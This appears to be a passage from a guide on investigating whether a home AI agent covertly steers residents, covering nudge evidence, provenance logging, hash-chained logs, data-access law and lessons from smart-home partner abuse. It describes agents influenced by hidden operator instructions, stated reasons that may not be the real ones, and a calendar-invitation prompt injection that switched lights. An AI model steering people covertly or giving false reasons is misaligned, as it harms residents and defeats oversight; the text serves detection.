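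This conflicts less with the field experiments than it appears to. The participants had to choose a number and were not sitting in an actual room. A student who comes back to a slightly cool room at ten at night has not been asked to choose anything, and can put up with the cold more easily than work out how to use the thermostat. The conference result suggests that telling residents about a default and asking them to confirm it would weaken its effect, which would make disclosure a remedy as well as a courtesy.

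Small changes in settings may also have little cumulative effect over a year. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) followed homes for 18 months after smart thermostats were installed in a random subset of them, and found no significant effect on energy use. One likely reason is that residents overrode the settings. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) did find savings when a programme adjusted the thermostats automatically, even though residents could override it at any time. A home agent is more like the automated programme, since it keeps acting without waiting for anyone to set a schedule.

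An agent's effects may persist after it is switched off. Two weeks after the Delaware resets stopped, settings in the treated rooms were still 0.8°F to 1.1°F lower than expected from the control rooms. So if a household switches its agent off for two weeks and nothing changes back, the agent may still have been responsible. Equipment can also prolong an effect, because a household that buys a more efficient boiler keeps saving energy whatever its members do. *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 38 field experiments on a common energy-saving nudge to separate the effect of equipment from that of habit. It compares treated and control homes after the original residents have moved out, taking their habits with them but leaving the equipment behind.

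### Temperature itself

The OECD and Delaware experiments show how people respond to a thermostat setting. They did not measure whether a cooler room makes people go to bed or order a hot meal, which are the effects the agent in the imaginary household would exploit.

There is better evidence that temperature affects how people perform. In *Battle for the thermostat*, Chang and Kajackaite tested 543 people in rooms at different temperatures. In warmer rooms, women did better on mathematical and verbal tasks and men did worse, with the larger change among women. A laboratory test is very different from an evening at home, but opposite effects matter for detection because they can cancel out in a household's average. If an agent warms the living room and one person becomes more alert while another becomes less so, the average may not change. The investigator should therefore examine each person's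 behaviour separately, where residents agree to it.

### Music, warmth and dim light in shops

The boldest claims about how surroundings change behaviour come from marketing. Rosenius's *Ambient Communication* recounts a well-known experiment in which a shop alternated French and German music beside its wines. It reports that French wine sales rose by 330% when French music played, and that German wine outsold French when German music played.

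A percentage like that means little without the number of bottles. A rise from three bottles to thirteen is about 330%, and a few customers buying for a party could cause it. The claim also appeared in the trade press as an argument for designing surroundings to change behaviour, so its author had a reason to prefer the most impressive version. These problems don't make the finding false. Music may well tip a choice between two similar wines for someone who has already decided to buy one, and an agent that controls both the speakers and the grocery order could try the same thing. But an investigator should not expect an effect nearly that large.

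Claims that warm shops make people spend more, or that dim restaurants encourage people to eat more, deserve at least as much caution. Shoppers have already come to look at things for sale, so an effect on them may not carry over to people at home, who may have no purchase in mind. A correlation between dim evenings and takeaway orders would also be poor evidence that lighting affects ordering, because it gets dark at about the time people become hungry.

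### The dispute over nudges

The thermostat results are part of a wider debate about whether nudges work. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and control groups, divided by the standard deviation. At 0.43, a randomly chosen person from the nudged group would show more of the intended behaviour than one from the control group about 62% of the time.

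But journals prefer striking results, so many trials that find no effect stay unpublished. In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues estimated that the average without this bias would be d = 0.04, which lowers the 62% to 51%. Their correction relies on a statistical model of which studies go missing, and the average covers very different methods, so particular nudges may still work well.

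DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided selective publication by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the nudges raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

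The government trials mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, which a person has to read and act on. A default takes effect when the person does nothing, which is a good reason to expect thermostat defaults to hold up better than the average nudge. The published estimates may still be too high, because the OECD experiment might never have appeared in a journal if it had found no effect.

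Nudges can also push people in the opposite direction to the one intended. Nelson-Poteet cites an estimate by Mertens and colleagues that about 15% of nudges do this. A test that checks only for the change an operator would want, such as more takeaway orders, will miss a household that reacts by ordering less.

Covert persuasion in words may be similarly weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The study measured political opinions rather than behaviour such as bedtimes, but the result is another reason to design a detector for small effects.

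### The size to look for

For a thermostat default, a reasonable target is a shift of about 0.25°C in the settings people choose for each degree the default changes. That is slightly less than one step on the Delaware thermostats, which moved by 0.5°F (0.28°C) at a time. For purchases, a reasonable target based on the government trials is a shift of one or two percentage points. A family that orders takeaway on 20 evenings out of 100 would then order on 21 or 22 without noticing the change.

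One household may never produce enough records to reveal a change that small, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the data needed. If the investigator's method could not have detected a rise smaller than ten points, the investigator should say so, and the answer to the fourth question remains "unknown".

| Channel | Plausible effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default temperature | The chosen setting moves by a quarter to a half of the change in the default, provided the change is small | Moderate. Field experiments in offices and student rooms roughly agree, but hypothetical choices did not follow the default |
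| Room temperature itself | Better or worse concentration, depending on the person. Effects on bedtimes and orders are unknown | Weak for homes. One large laboratory experiment measured test performance |
| Light | Some change in walking or use of the stairs, of uncertain size | Weak. The studies are small or lack a good comparison |
| Sound | Possibly a shift between similar products | Very weak. The large figure comes from a trade-press retelling |
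| Nudges in general | One or two percentage points | Strong for messages from governments, but indirect for changes to a room |

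## Keeping a log that shows who changed what and why

Nobody will notice from memory that a household ordered two extra takeaways in a hundred evenings. An investigator needs a record of what the agent did and what people did afterwards, and most connected homes already keep part of one. When an agent lowers the living-room light at 20:40, a typical consumer app might keep this entry:

> 20:40 Living-room light: 40%

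If a log entry records only that a light changed, a resident can't tell from it how bright the light was before, whether the agent, a timer or another resident changed it, or who gained from the change.

Filling gaps in a log from neighbouring entries is unreliable. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a log in which a sensor detects motion at 11:13, someone unlocks the front door at 11:13, and a light comes on at 11:14. The motion, the unlocking or something else could have triggered the light. The paper's survey of several commercial smart-home platforms found that most kept activity logs, but none of the logs was good enough to diagnose an attack.

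### What to record

Suppose that the television came on at 20:39, and that in October a resident had told the agent to dim the light to 55% for television. The operator also rents out films. Three days before the evening in question, it instructed its agents to use "cinema lighting" whenever it has a film on offer. A full entry for the same change would look like this:

| Field | Entry for 20:40 | Question | What is lost without it |
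|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday 12 November 2026; command sent 20:40:07, lamp confirmed 20:40:08 | When did it happen? | The order of causes and effects |
| Device | Living-room ceiling light | What changed? | Any pattern specific to one room |
| Old and new state | 70% → 40% | How large was the change? | The difference between a big drop and a tiny one |
| Initiator | Home agent, using its own account; model version | Who or what made the change? | The line between the agent's changes and the residents' |
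| Triggering event | Television on at 20:39 | Why at that moment? | A way to rule out coincidences |
| Data the agent had read | Resident's 55% rule (3 October); operator's "cinema lighting" instruction (9 November); tonight's film offer | What could have influenced the choice? | Any sign of the operator's instruction |
| Options considered | No change, 55%, 40% | What else could the agent have done? | Evidence that a milder option was available |
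| Stated reason | "Reducing glare on the screen" | What purpose did the agent give? | A claim to test against later behaviour |
| Commercial interest | Operator earns a fee on each rental | Who gains? | The beneficiary |
| What the person did next | Rented a film at 20:52; left the light alone until 23:10 | Did behaviour move? | Any chance of measuring an effect |

The entry also needs links between these items, so that a reader can follow the provenance chain:

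> Operator's instruction and resident's rule → television on → agent chooses 40% → command to hub → lamp at 40%

Someone reading the bare entry would probably assume the change was the resident's own television setting. The full entry shows that the light is 15 percentage points dimmer than the resident asked for, and that an operator's instruction may explain the difference. This doesn't prove covert influence, because the resident may have turned on the television to rent a film. But the investigator now knows to compare evenings when a film was on offer with evenings when none was.

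That comparison also requires entries for evenings when the agent left the light alone or used the resident's 55%. The log should therefore include each time the agent considered a change and decided against it.

A language model may choose a setting of 40% without weighing any alternatives, yet it can produce a plausible list of them if asked afterwards what else it considered. The software should therefore record options only if the agent generated them before choosing, and otherwise enter "none recorded". If the agent chooses partly at random, the log should also give the probability of each option, which makes it easier to estimate the effects of its choices later.

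The operator has to fill in the commercial interest field, since the model may have no information about the contracts. "None" and "not known" need to be separate answers. For the last field, as with the mandate, the investigator should decide in advance which behaviours to record and for how long, for example purchases, bedtimes and manual changes over the next three hours.

### Tracing a change back to its cause

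In a home with dozens of automations, one app's output often triggers another app, and nobody could write out these chains by hand. Wang and colleagues built ProvThings to record them automatically and tested it on Samsung's SmartThings platform.

ProvThings represents events as a graph, based on a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Each node is a piece of data, such as a motion reading; an action, such as switching on a lamp; or an app or device responsible for an action. Links run from each action back to the data it used and the action that prompted it. An investigator can trace backwards from a lamp that came on to find the cause, or forwards from a door code that a resident typed in to find where it went.

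ProvThings collects this information by adding instructions to each app's source code to report what the app does as it runs. Recording every step would produce too much detail to read, so ProvThings keeps only the steps relevant to sensitive data (such as sensor readings, users' inputs and messages from the internet) or sensitive commands (such as unlocking a door).

Logging the causes of events takes little storage and adds little delay, so an operator has little reason to leave them out on either ground. For 168,000 events, ProvThings stored 89 megabytes, compared with 29 for the platform's ordinary event log and 219 for a version that recorded everything. A busy home with 500 events a day would need about 260 kilobytes a day, or less than 100 megabytes a year. In two tests with physical devices, the extra instructions slowed the response by about 5%.

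Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary customer, Alice, who comes home to find her door open and some belongings missing. Tracing the unlock command back leads to an app that was supposed to lock the door whenever she left. The app had fetched the word "unlock" from an attacker's website a month earlier, on the day she installed it, and sent the command once she was out. A log of only the day of the theft would have shown little more than Alice leaving home. An operator's instruction about lighting could also take effect a month after it was given.

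The same tracing can distinguish an agent's choice from a fault. If a kitchen light keeps going off and the graph contains an "off" command each time, someone can trace its source. If there is no command, the light is probably defective.

In the main evaluation, Wang and colleagues wrote apps that carried out 26 known kinds of attack, and ProvThings reconstructed all of them. Two of the researchers had worked out the correct graphs by reading the code, and one of them had also written the attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that the system captures what an app's code does, but weaker evidence that someone outside the team could use the graphs to solve an unfamiliar case. The team also designed a simpler interface for ordinary residents, which pauses an unusual command, shows what led to it and lets them decide whether to allow it. They had not yet tested this interface with users.

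In 2019 Wang and several colleagues began checking a home's rules for dangerous combinations before they cause trouble. Neither approach was designed for agents built on language models. ProvThings can follow data through an ordinary app because the code determines what happens to it at each step. A language model takes in the resident's rule, the operator's instruction and the film offer together, and produces "40%". A provenance graph can link the command to all three, but it can't show which of them led the model to choose that number.

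### What current products record

The Activity page in the Google Home app lists events from Google's own devices. According to Google, residents need a paid Google Home Premium subscription to see activity from other companies' lights, appliances and media devices. In a home with another brand's lamps and no subscription, the 20:40 change may not appear. Google's examples of events include permission changes and data access by linked services, which could help show when an outside agent gained access, but they don't include reasons for device changes.

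Google also lets a home's administrators decide whether other members can see its history, so the person with the most reason to check it may not be able to.

Amazon keeps one history of the status and use of connected devices and another of what people asked Alexa and how it replied, according to its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. To find out whether anyone asked for the light to change at 20:40, a resident has to compare the times in both. If there is no matching request, Alexa may have acted on its own, or someone may have changed the light by hand, since the device history can include manual changes too. Alexa's Hunches feature, for example, can turn off lights when it infers that everyone is out, and Amazon enables some of these automatic actions by default.

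Home Assistant comes closest to recording the full entry. It attaches a context to each event, with an identifier for the event's origin, the user who started it (if known) and any earlier context that led to it. In Home Assistant's example, a resident's phone arrives home and starts an automation that turns on the living-room light. The contexts link the light turning on to the phone's arrival.

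Each time an automation runs, Home Assistant also records a trace, a step-by-step account of the run. The trace includes the trigger, the conditions, the variables that changed and the branches the automation didn't take, according to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*. It also keeps the automation's settings from that run, so a later edit can't hide what the rule used to be.

Attribution is sometimes incomplete because some triggers don't generate a context. In *Work with "Triggered by" in automations*, a discussion on Home Assistant's community forum, a user reports turning off a light by hand a second after an automation had turned it on. The history attributed the manual change to the automation. Another member asked for more evidence, because a faulty device might have been the cause. An investigator can test for such errors by making a few changes by hand, noting the times and checking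 what the log attributes each change to.

Traces also cover only Home Assistant's own automations and scripts. An agent such as Claude makes its choices outside Home Assistant, so any record of its reasons stays with the company that runs it. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes how these agents sign in through a Home Assistant account. If a resident lends the agent their own account, the log may attribute the agent's changes to the resident. A separate account avoids this, and it doesn't need administrator rights if the agent only controls devices.

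Car records are less useful. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, but it stores details such as speed, braking and seat-belt use only for a few seconds around a crash, so it can't help explain an odd route home. A location history can show where the car went, but not which roads the assistant rejected or whether anyone paid to have the car take that route.

| Record | Does it show a cause? | How long it lasts |
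|---|---|---|
| Google Home history | Google's examples give no reasons for device changes | Up to 60 days, or up to two years for thermostats |
| Alexa device history | No, though a matching request may appear in the conversation history | 30 days in the app; older entries on request, unless someone has deleted them |
| Home Assistant traces | Yes, for its own automations | The last five runs of each automation, unless the user raises the limit |
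| A car's event data recorder | Only for crashes | A few seconds around the crash |

None of the companies' help pages mentions a field for the operator's commercial interest. Investigators will usually have to identify that interest from contracts, partner programmes or the operator itself.

### When the operator keeps the log

ProvThings assumes that the platform's cloud service and the devices are trustworthy. Wang and colleagues defend this as a practical choice, and it makes sense when the main worry is a malicious app, but not when the operator is a suspect, because the operator could alter or omit log entries.

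An outside agent with an administrator account can read all of Home Assistant's logs and perform any action, according to Home Assistant. It can therefore learn what the household is recording and may be able to delete some of it.

The simplest check on the log is an independent sensor, such as a light meter or thermometer with its own memory, which the agent can't control. A light meter will confirm that the room became darker at 20:40 even if the official log has no entry, but it can't show who was responsible.

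The home's internet router could provide more evidence. *A Framework for Evaluating the Security and Privacy of Smart-Home Devices* (Mangar, Pierson and Kotz, 2024) proposes a concept for a device, the HomeCube, that would replace the router and monitor traffic both inside the home and to the internet. An ordinary router can already show that a hub received a message from the operator's servers just before the light changed. However, encryption usually hides the message's contents, and many lamps connect to their hub by radio, bypassing the router.

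Hash-chaining makes it harder to rewrite a log. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text, and changing a single character produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the operator later changes "40%" to "55%", that entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

An operator who changes an entry in a hash-chained log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent this, the system should automatically send the latest hash each night to someone outside the operator's control, such as an advocate. If the operator then changes an earlier entry, the recalculated hash won't match that person's copy. A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or a change that the operator never logged, so it works best alongside an independent sensor.

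### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Dimming the light does reduce glare, but the agent may have chosen 40% for a different reason from the one stated in the 20:40 entry. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Investigators should record a stated reason as a claim and test it.

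If the log contains everything the model received, along with the model's version, an investigator can test the effect of the operator's instruction by replaying the decision without it. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the test needs many runs with the instruction and many without it. If the agent chooses a setting of 40% in most runs with the instruction and 55% in most runs without it, glare isn't the whole explanation for its choice.

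Outsiders will usually need the operator's help to do this, because they rarely have the full instructions. They should also disconnect the devices first. Home Assistant warns that even in an ordinary test, a simulated trigger starts every automation that reacts to it, and that those automations control real devices.

### Entries that disappear

Amazon's 30-day view barely covers a four-week baseline, and it would have narrowly missed the cause of Alice's burglary. Home Assistant's limit of five traces can cover a much shorter period. A run that stops immediately because a condition isn't met still counts toward the five, so an automation that starts often can replace the traces from the evening of interest within hours. A power cut can also erase all the traces since the last restart.

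Anyone who suspects a problem should save copies of the logs before changing any settings. On Google Home and Alexa, that means exporting or photographing the relevant history every week and checking whether automatic deletion is on. Alexa users can set device history to delete after 3 or 18 months. Amazon says it may still keep general patterns after that, such as a habit of turning the thermostat down at night, and that the device's manufacturer may have separate records. Home Assistant users can store more traces by adding a line to an automation's configuration.

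### A log of private life

Mangar and colleagues point out that each device in a home may collect only a little data, but the combined data reveals a lot about people's habits. They cite research in which an eavesdropper could tell from a home camera's encrypted traffic when residents were watching television or getting dressed. The full 20:40 entry reveals even more, because it links the lights to what someone watched, what they bought and when they went to bed. An abusive partner could use such a log to monitor someone.

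Sharing a log creates further risks. A downloaded Home Assistant trace can contain passwords, the names of people in the home and someone's location, so users should remove these before posting it or sending it to an expert.

An investigator can limit the intrusion by recording only the kind of device action under suspicion, for a fixed period, with the agreement of every adult in the home. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies let customers choose how much detail to keep, how long to keep it and who to share it with, and that companies track who has looked at the data. People with the technical skill can store the log on their own server.

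A household can delete the text of old entries without breaking a hash chain if the chain links the entries' hashes rather than their full text, and the household keeps the hashes. Someone might still work out a short entry by trying every likely wording until the hash matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash, and deleting the number along with the text, prevents this.

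### Rights to the operator's records

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, entitles users of connected products to the data that the products and their related services generate, provided the company holding the data can readily obtain it. The company must supply the data free of charge and without undue delay, along with the information needed to interpret it. Where relevant and technically feasible, access must be continuous and in real time. Users can also have most of this data sent directly to someone else, such as a researcher or a repair firm.

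The Act also covers virtual assistants to the extent that they interact with a connected product. For the 20:40 change, a household should therefore be able to obtain the lamp's old and new states, the time, and probably the fact that the command came from the assistant.

The Data Act is much less certain to cover the agent's decision records. It excludes information that a company infers or derives from the raw data through substantial further work, especially with complex proprietary algorithms. An operator could argue that this exclusion applies to the options its agent considered and the scores the agent gave them. The operator could also invoke trade secrets to impose confidentiality conditions or, in exceptional cases, to refuse access. The Act doesn't require a company to start recording reasons it hasn't kept, and the operator's contracts with film distributors aren't product data.

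The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills some of the gap by letting people ask any company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including inferences such as "usually watches films on Thursdays". The company normally has a month to reply. This right is particularly useful to a resident who neither owns nor rents the device and so may not count as a user under the Data Act. The GDPR also gives people a right to learn about the logic behind some automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but dimming a lamp almost certainly doesn't have such effects.

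The United States has no general federal equivalent of either law. About twenty states have broad privacy laws that let residents obtain their personal data, and California's also covers inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone. State laws that provide a right to an explanation generally apply it to major decisions, such as those about credit or employment. Federal law treats the data in a car's event data recorder as the property of the owner or lessee, but that data covers only crashes. How much an American household can find out about its lights or its route home therefore depends heavily on what the product shows and which state the household lives in.

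In either jurisdiction, a specific request is more likely to succeed. For the 20:40 change, the household could ask for every command sent to the living-room light between 1 and 30 November, the account and event that started each one, and any operator instructions about lighting that were in force at the time. It should note what the company leaves out. A refusal is weak evidence of steering, because a company may have ordinary reasons to protect its instructions, but the investigator can use it to identify which fields to mark "not known".

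## What smart-home abuse cases teach about first signs and safe inquiry

A household that asks an operator for its records already suspects something. When people have used connected devices to frighten or control a partner, the partner's suspicion has often begun with a small event that made no sense. In *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, Bowles (2018) reported for the New York Times on calls to helplines and shelters. One woman turned on her air conditioner and it switched off without her touching it. Another found that the code for her front door changed every day. A third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was outside. Bowles wrote that the callers felt as if they were going crazy.

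In smart-home abuse cases, one person changes another's surroundings without explaining why. These cases are the closest documented parallel to covert influence through device actions, although the abusers used ordinary phone apps, not AI agents.

### What the studies recorded

Bowles drew on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. All the victims who described harassment were women, many from wealthy areas where the devices had caught on early. Lawyers and domestic violence workers corroborated their accounts.

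Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed 17 advocates and three survivors recruited through eight American victim-support organisations. The participants described 39 instances of abuse, mostly spying. Fourteen of the 20 mentioned hidden trackers and 13 mentioned hidden cameras, but only about a third had come across someone changing the lights, temperature or sound in a partner's home. In one of those cases, flickering lights kept the victim awake and swings in temperature raised the energy bill. Most of the accounts are second-hand, so they may leave out what the victim noticed first.

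Two doctoral projects relied more on survivors. Alves Leitao (2021), in *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse*, interviewed survivors and support workers, then ran workshops with both groups on how abusers could use smart-home devices. An earlier part of the research analysed three online forums for victims, according to a summary by Never Work in Theory. Knittel (2023), in *Smart Homes, Smart Harms*, studied a relationship-advice forum on Reddit and interviewed survivors in Michigan.

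Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues' *Abuse Vectors*, also from 2023, reports the widest search. The team ran 25,000 Google searches, such as "spy on wife using camera", and collected about 70,000 web pages. After software removed many irrelevant pages, the researchers read 320 of the rest, and 162 of those discussed abuse with connected devices, of 32 types. Because the searches were designed to find abuse, the pages show what abusers can do but not how often they do it. The researchers also took the stories at face value. When they repeated the search on DuckDuckGo, 56 new pages yielded only one new method, so they had probably found most of the methods that people discuss online in English.

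They sorted the methods into four "abuse vectors" based on whether the victim knows where the device is, whether the abuser owns or shares it, and whether the abuser is using its main function. The last column below suggests where an investigator might look first.

| Abuse vector | What defines it | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert spying | The victim doesn't know about the device, or where it is | A baby monitor placed out of view | The rooms, and the router's list of connected devices |
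| Unauthorised access | The abuser should no longer have access | A former partner who has moved out keeps changing the thermostat | Authorised users, phones and agents |
| Repurposing | An owner misuses a secondary feature | Listening in through Drop In, Alexa's intercom | Feature settings |
| Intended use | An owner misuses the main function | A partner turns the heating far too low | A log that names who made each change |

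Stephenson and colleagues consider intended use the hardest of these to stop. Someone who reviews the account will find nothing wrong, because the abuser has every permission the device requires.

### How common it is

Recent surveys measure abuse through technology in general and don't give a separate rate for smart-home devices. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults. Of those adults, 51% had experienced some form of abuse through technology, and 37% of that group, or roughly one in five of all adults surveyed, said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship. eSafety thinks surveys undercount controlling behaviour because their questions cover single incidents and miss the pattern.

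*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that technology had played a part in the abuse of about half the women they had seen in the previous four weeks. Professionals interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, but the survey's organisers think the figures are probably too low. Abusers most often signed in to the women's accounts or used their phones. An investigator who hears about a thermostat behaving strangely should therefore ask about phones and email as well.

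### Why people took so long to recognise it

One partner usually installed the devices, understood them and held the passwords. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020), a review of earlier research, explains that the owner's account can manage other users, keep the usage history and revoke access. A victim who wanted to investigate often needed permission from the person they suspected. One survivor asked Amazon to disconnect a former partner from the doorbell, and Amazon replied that this required the former partner's password.

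Each event also looked like a fault or a lapse of memory. In one example from *Abuse Vectors*, an abuser changes the code on the front door, persuades the victim that they have forgotten it, and changes it again the next day. A single failed code is trivial, but *A Domestic Violence Dystopia*, a law review article, argues that remedies work best when they treat device abuse as part of a system of harm and not as isolated incidents. Detection should do the same, because someone who reports each event separately to a locksmith, an electrician and a broadband company may get a reasonable explanation from each without anyone investigating.

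Some abusers lied about what they could do. One survivor stopped suspecting the doorbell because the partner denied having access to it. Other survivors found that officials would not act without proof. One told Stephenson and colleagues that nobody cared "unless you're bleeding" or visibly bruised. Survivors in Knittel's research avoided the police and turned to friends and relatives who were good with technology. They feared other people's judgement and were unsure what the devices recorded.

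Victims often had no proof. When Stephenson and colleagues wrote in 2023, Philips Hue lights had no easily accessible log, and Nest thermostats recorded who made each change but kept the details for only ten days. (Google now keeps thermostat history for longer.) Ring doorbells could record when someone watched the live video, but not who had watched it, and any user could delete the entry. One advocate's client was certain that her partner was changing the thermostat, because nobody else could control it, but she had no evidence.

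### What exposed the abuse

Account reviews produced some of the clearest evidence. One survivor searched the doorbell's settings and found the partner's smartphone listed as an authorised device. The survivor also saw the partner's contacts on a smart speaker, which showed that his account was still connected.

A list of connected devices can reveal hidden ones that a search of the rooms misses. In one case, a technician checking a router noticed hidden cameras connected to it. About half of the participants in the interview study knew of devices that were discovered by accident, such as a camera whose low-battery light came on.

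Timing often gave the first clue. Knittel describes Maggie, whose former boyfriend called to ask where she was going whenever she left the house with their baby. She suspected that he was following her or had someone watching. Her new boyfriend eventually noticed a camera that her former boyfriend had installed behind the television while visiting their son. A dated diary, which support organisations recommend keeping, would have let her compare his calls with the times she went out. The case for comparing a diary with a device log still rests mostly on common sense, because few of the devices in these studies kept a useful log.

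Removing someone's access can also help show whether they were controlling a device. One abuser had locked his partner out of the thermostat by changing its code, and the victim was able to reset it after a judge asked him for the code at a restraining-order hearing. If the temperature behaves normally after a change like that, the previous user is the most likely explanation. That user may still be responsible if the problem continues, because they may have kept their access or left a stored routine running. *Abuse Vectors* mentions a man who changed his doorbell password twice and found that his former partner could still access the device.

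Some people recognised the abuse only after leaving home. The manager of a Californian shelter told Bowles that residents arrived with stories of thermostats jumping to 100°F (38°C) or speakers blasting music, and realised after a few days that someone had been abusing them. The manager's account shows how residents reinterpreted these events, but not who caused any particular one.

### An intake procedure

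When someone reports that their home is behaving strangely, the investigator doesn't know whether the cause is a fault, an operator, an AI agent or someone else in the home. The steps below address the most dangerous possibility first.

1. **Take the report seriously without assuming a cause.** Write down what the person noticed before suggesting an explanation. People can misjudge what has happened in their own rooms, as many of the students in the Delaware thermostat experiment did.

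2. **Check for danger.** Speak to the person alone, on a device that nobody else in the home can open. Ask whether they are afraid of anyone, whether someone seems to know things they shouldn't, and what would happen if that person learned of the inquiry. If the answers are worrying, a domestic abuse advocate should help the person make a safety plan before anyone touches a device. Many advocates told Stephenson and colleagues that they knew little about smart devices, so the advocate may need the investigator's help as well.

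3. **Find out who can see the logs.** This includes the account holder, other administrators, linked agents and anyone who receives alerts. Some online portals for managing devices don't alert users to attempted logins, according to eSafety, so a lack of warnings doesn't mean that nobody else has signed in.

4. **Keep copies before changing settings.** Record the history, the list of users and the current settings, with the date. Photographing the screen with a safe phone is usually quieter than requesting an export, which may send an email to the account holder. Store the copies outside the shared accounts.

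5. **List accounts and devices.** Include the router, the car, email, family accounts, old phones, stored routines and any agent with permission to control the home. One device can have several ways in. To remove someone from an Alexa speaker, for example, a resident may have to deal with both an Alexa account and an Amazon Household.

6. **Start a diary.** Record events when they happen, before looking at the log, so that the log doesn't shape the memory. Uneventful evenings belong in it too, as do calls, visits and court dates that might explain the timing.

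A diary entry in the imaginary household might read:

> Tuesday 1 December, 20:50. The living room is cold. The display shows 19°C; I set it to 21°C at about 19:30. I'm alone in the house. J. texted at 20:55 to ask if I was off to bed.

The investigator can compare the temperature and times with the log. A thermostat wouldn't record the text message, which may matter more than anything else in the entry. If J. has access to the heating, the investigator should return to the question of danger.

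The diary should be kept where neither the suspected person nor the agent can read it. A shared calendar is a poor choice if the assistant that runs the heating also has access to it. A paper diary avoids this problem, but someone who lives with an abuser may need to leave it with a friend or an advocate.

### Why unplugging everything can backfire

Disconnecting a device can alert the abuser, who may notice that a camera feed has gone dark or a tracker has stopped moving, or get an email about a changed password. It may still be the right choice if the device is putting someone in immediate physical danger. A lawyer told Bowles that an abuser who sees a disabled device may become more violent. Alshehri and colleagues describe leaving a relationship as the most dangerous phase, because abusers normally escalate when they are about to lose control. In one case from the interview study, the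 police helped a woman remove a tracker from her car, and another appeared within days. She found more than ten over several months.

Disconnection can also destroy evidence. A factory reset may erase the settings and history that would have shown who was using the device, and an abuser who has been alerted may delete whatever remains online. Disconnecting the device also ends the pattern of activity before anyone has recorded it. One advocate suggested that a client who had found an AirTag, Apple's small tracking device, could keep it but leave it somewhere so that it no longer tracked her movements. This limited what the abuser could learn and preserved the evidence.

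Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bowles that people who don't know how an abuser is getting in may disconnect all their devices and become more isolated. They may lose the phone or internet connection they need to get help.

If an operator is the only suspect, a sudden disconnection is much less likely to put anyone in danger, though the household can still lose its records. But the investigator can't know at the start that the operator is the only suspect, so copying the records comes before changing settings in every case.

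### How far the comparison holds for an AI agent

The cases apply most directly when a person uses an agent to control someone else. A partner who tells an agent to keep the house at 15°C during the day is doing what others have done with a thermostat app. The agent may make this harder to prove, because its name may appear in the log instead of the partner's and the partner can blame the AI. The advocate's client who reasoned that nobody else could control the thermostat would also have had to consider the agent.

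An attacker may not need an account. eSafety cites a prompt injection demonstration in which researchers used calendar invitations to turn off lights and open blinds. An account review would not reveal such an attack, so the inventory should include everything the agent can read.

Smart-home abuse is a weaker guide to commercial steering and to aims an agent acquired in training. People who harass a partner through devices often want the effect to be felt. They may make a house unbearably hot to frighten someone, even if they deny causing it. An operator that earns money from takeaway orders gains nothing from frightening customers. It might cool a room by one degree to increase orders, which works better if nobody notices. An agent that learned to do the same would not benefit from fear either, and training would tend to discourage changes that prompted people to override it. Complaints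 will therefore reveal harassment far more often than the other two kinds of influence.

The studies probably overstate how well complaints work, even for abuse, because they could include only recognised cases. Hidden cameras are a partial exception to the idea that abusers want to be noticed. In this respect, they are closer to commercial steering. Many people who found one did so by accident.

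Automatic detection also has trouble with abuse by someone close to the victim. In *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied partners who get into a victim's smartphone. They argue that existing anomaly detection falls short in this situation, and try to identify both who is using the phone and what that person is doing. A home agent presents a similar problem. It has permission to change the heating, so neither its access nor a setting of 19°C is unusual. An investigator looking for a commercial aim, or one the agent has learned, will have to examine records from homes where nobody has complained.

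### When residents disagree about monitoring

Examining more records is also dangerous, because abusers use logs too. Five participants in the interview study described abusers who tracked a partner's movements through garage doors, alarms or motion-activated lights. One survivor said the cameras, garage door and alarm together felt like being in jail. *Abuse Vectors* describes a woman who searched her Amazon Echo's history for evidence that her partner was unfaithful. An investigator might search the same history for signs of covert influence, and this would affect the partner in much the same way.

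Smart-home abuse also affects people other than partners. About 13% of the relevant web pages in *Abuse Vectors* mentioned abuse of family members, 10% of roommates and 5% of workers such as nannies. A parent may want a full log of a teenager's evenings, and a homeowner may want the same for a carer. Either could sincerely believe that the agent is steering someone, and either could also use that concern as a pretext for getting the log.

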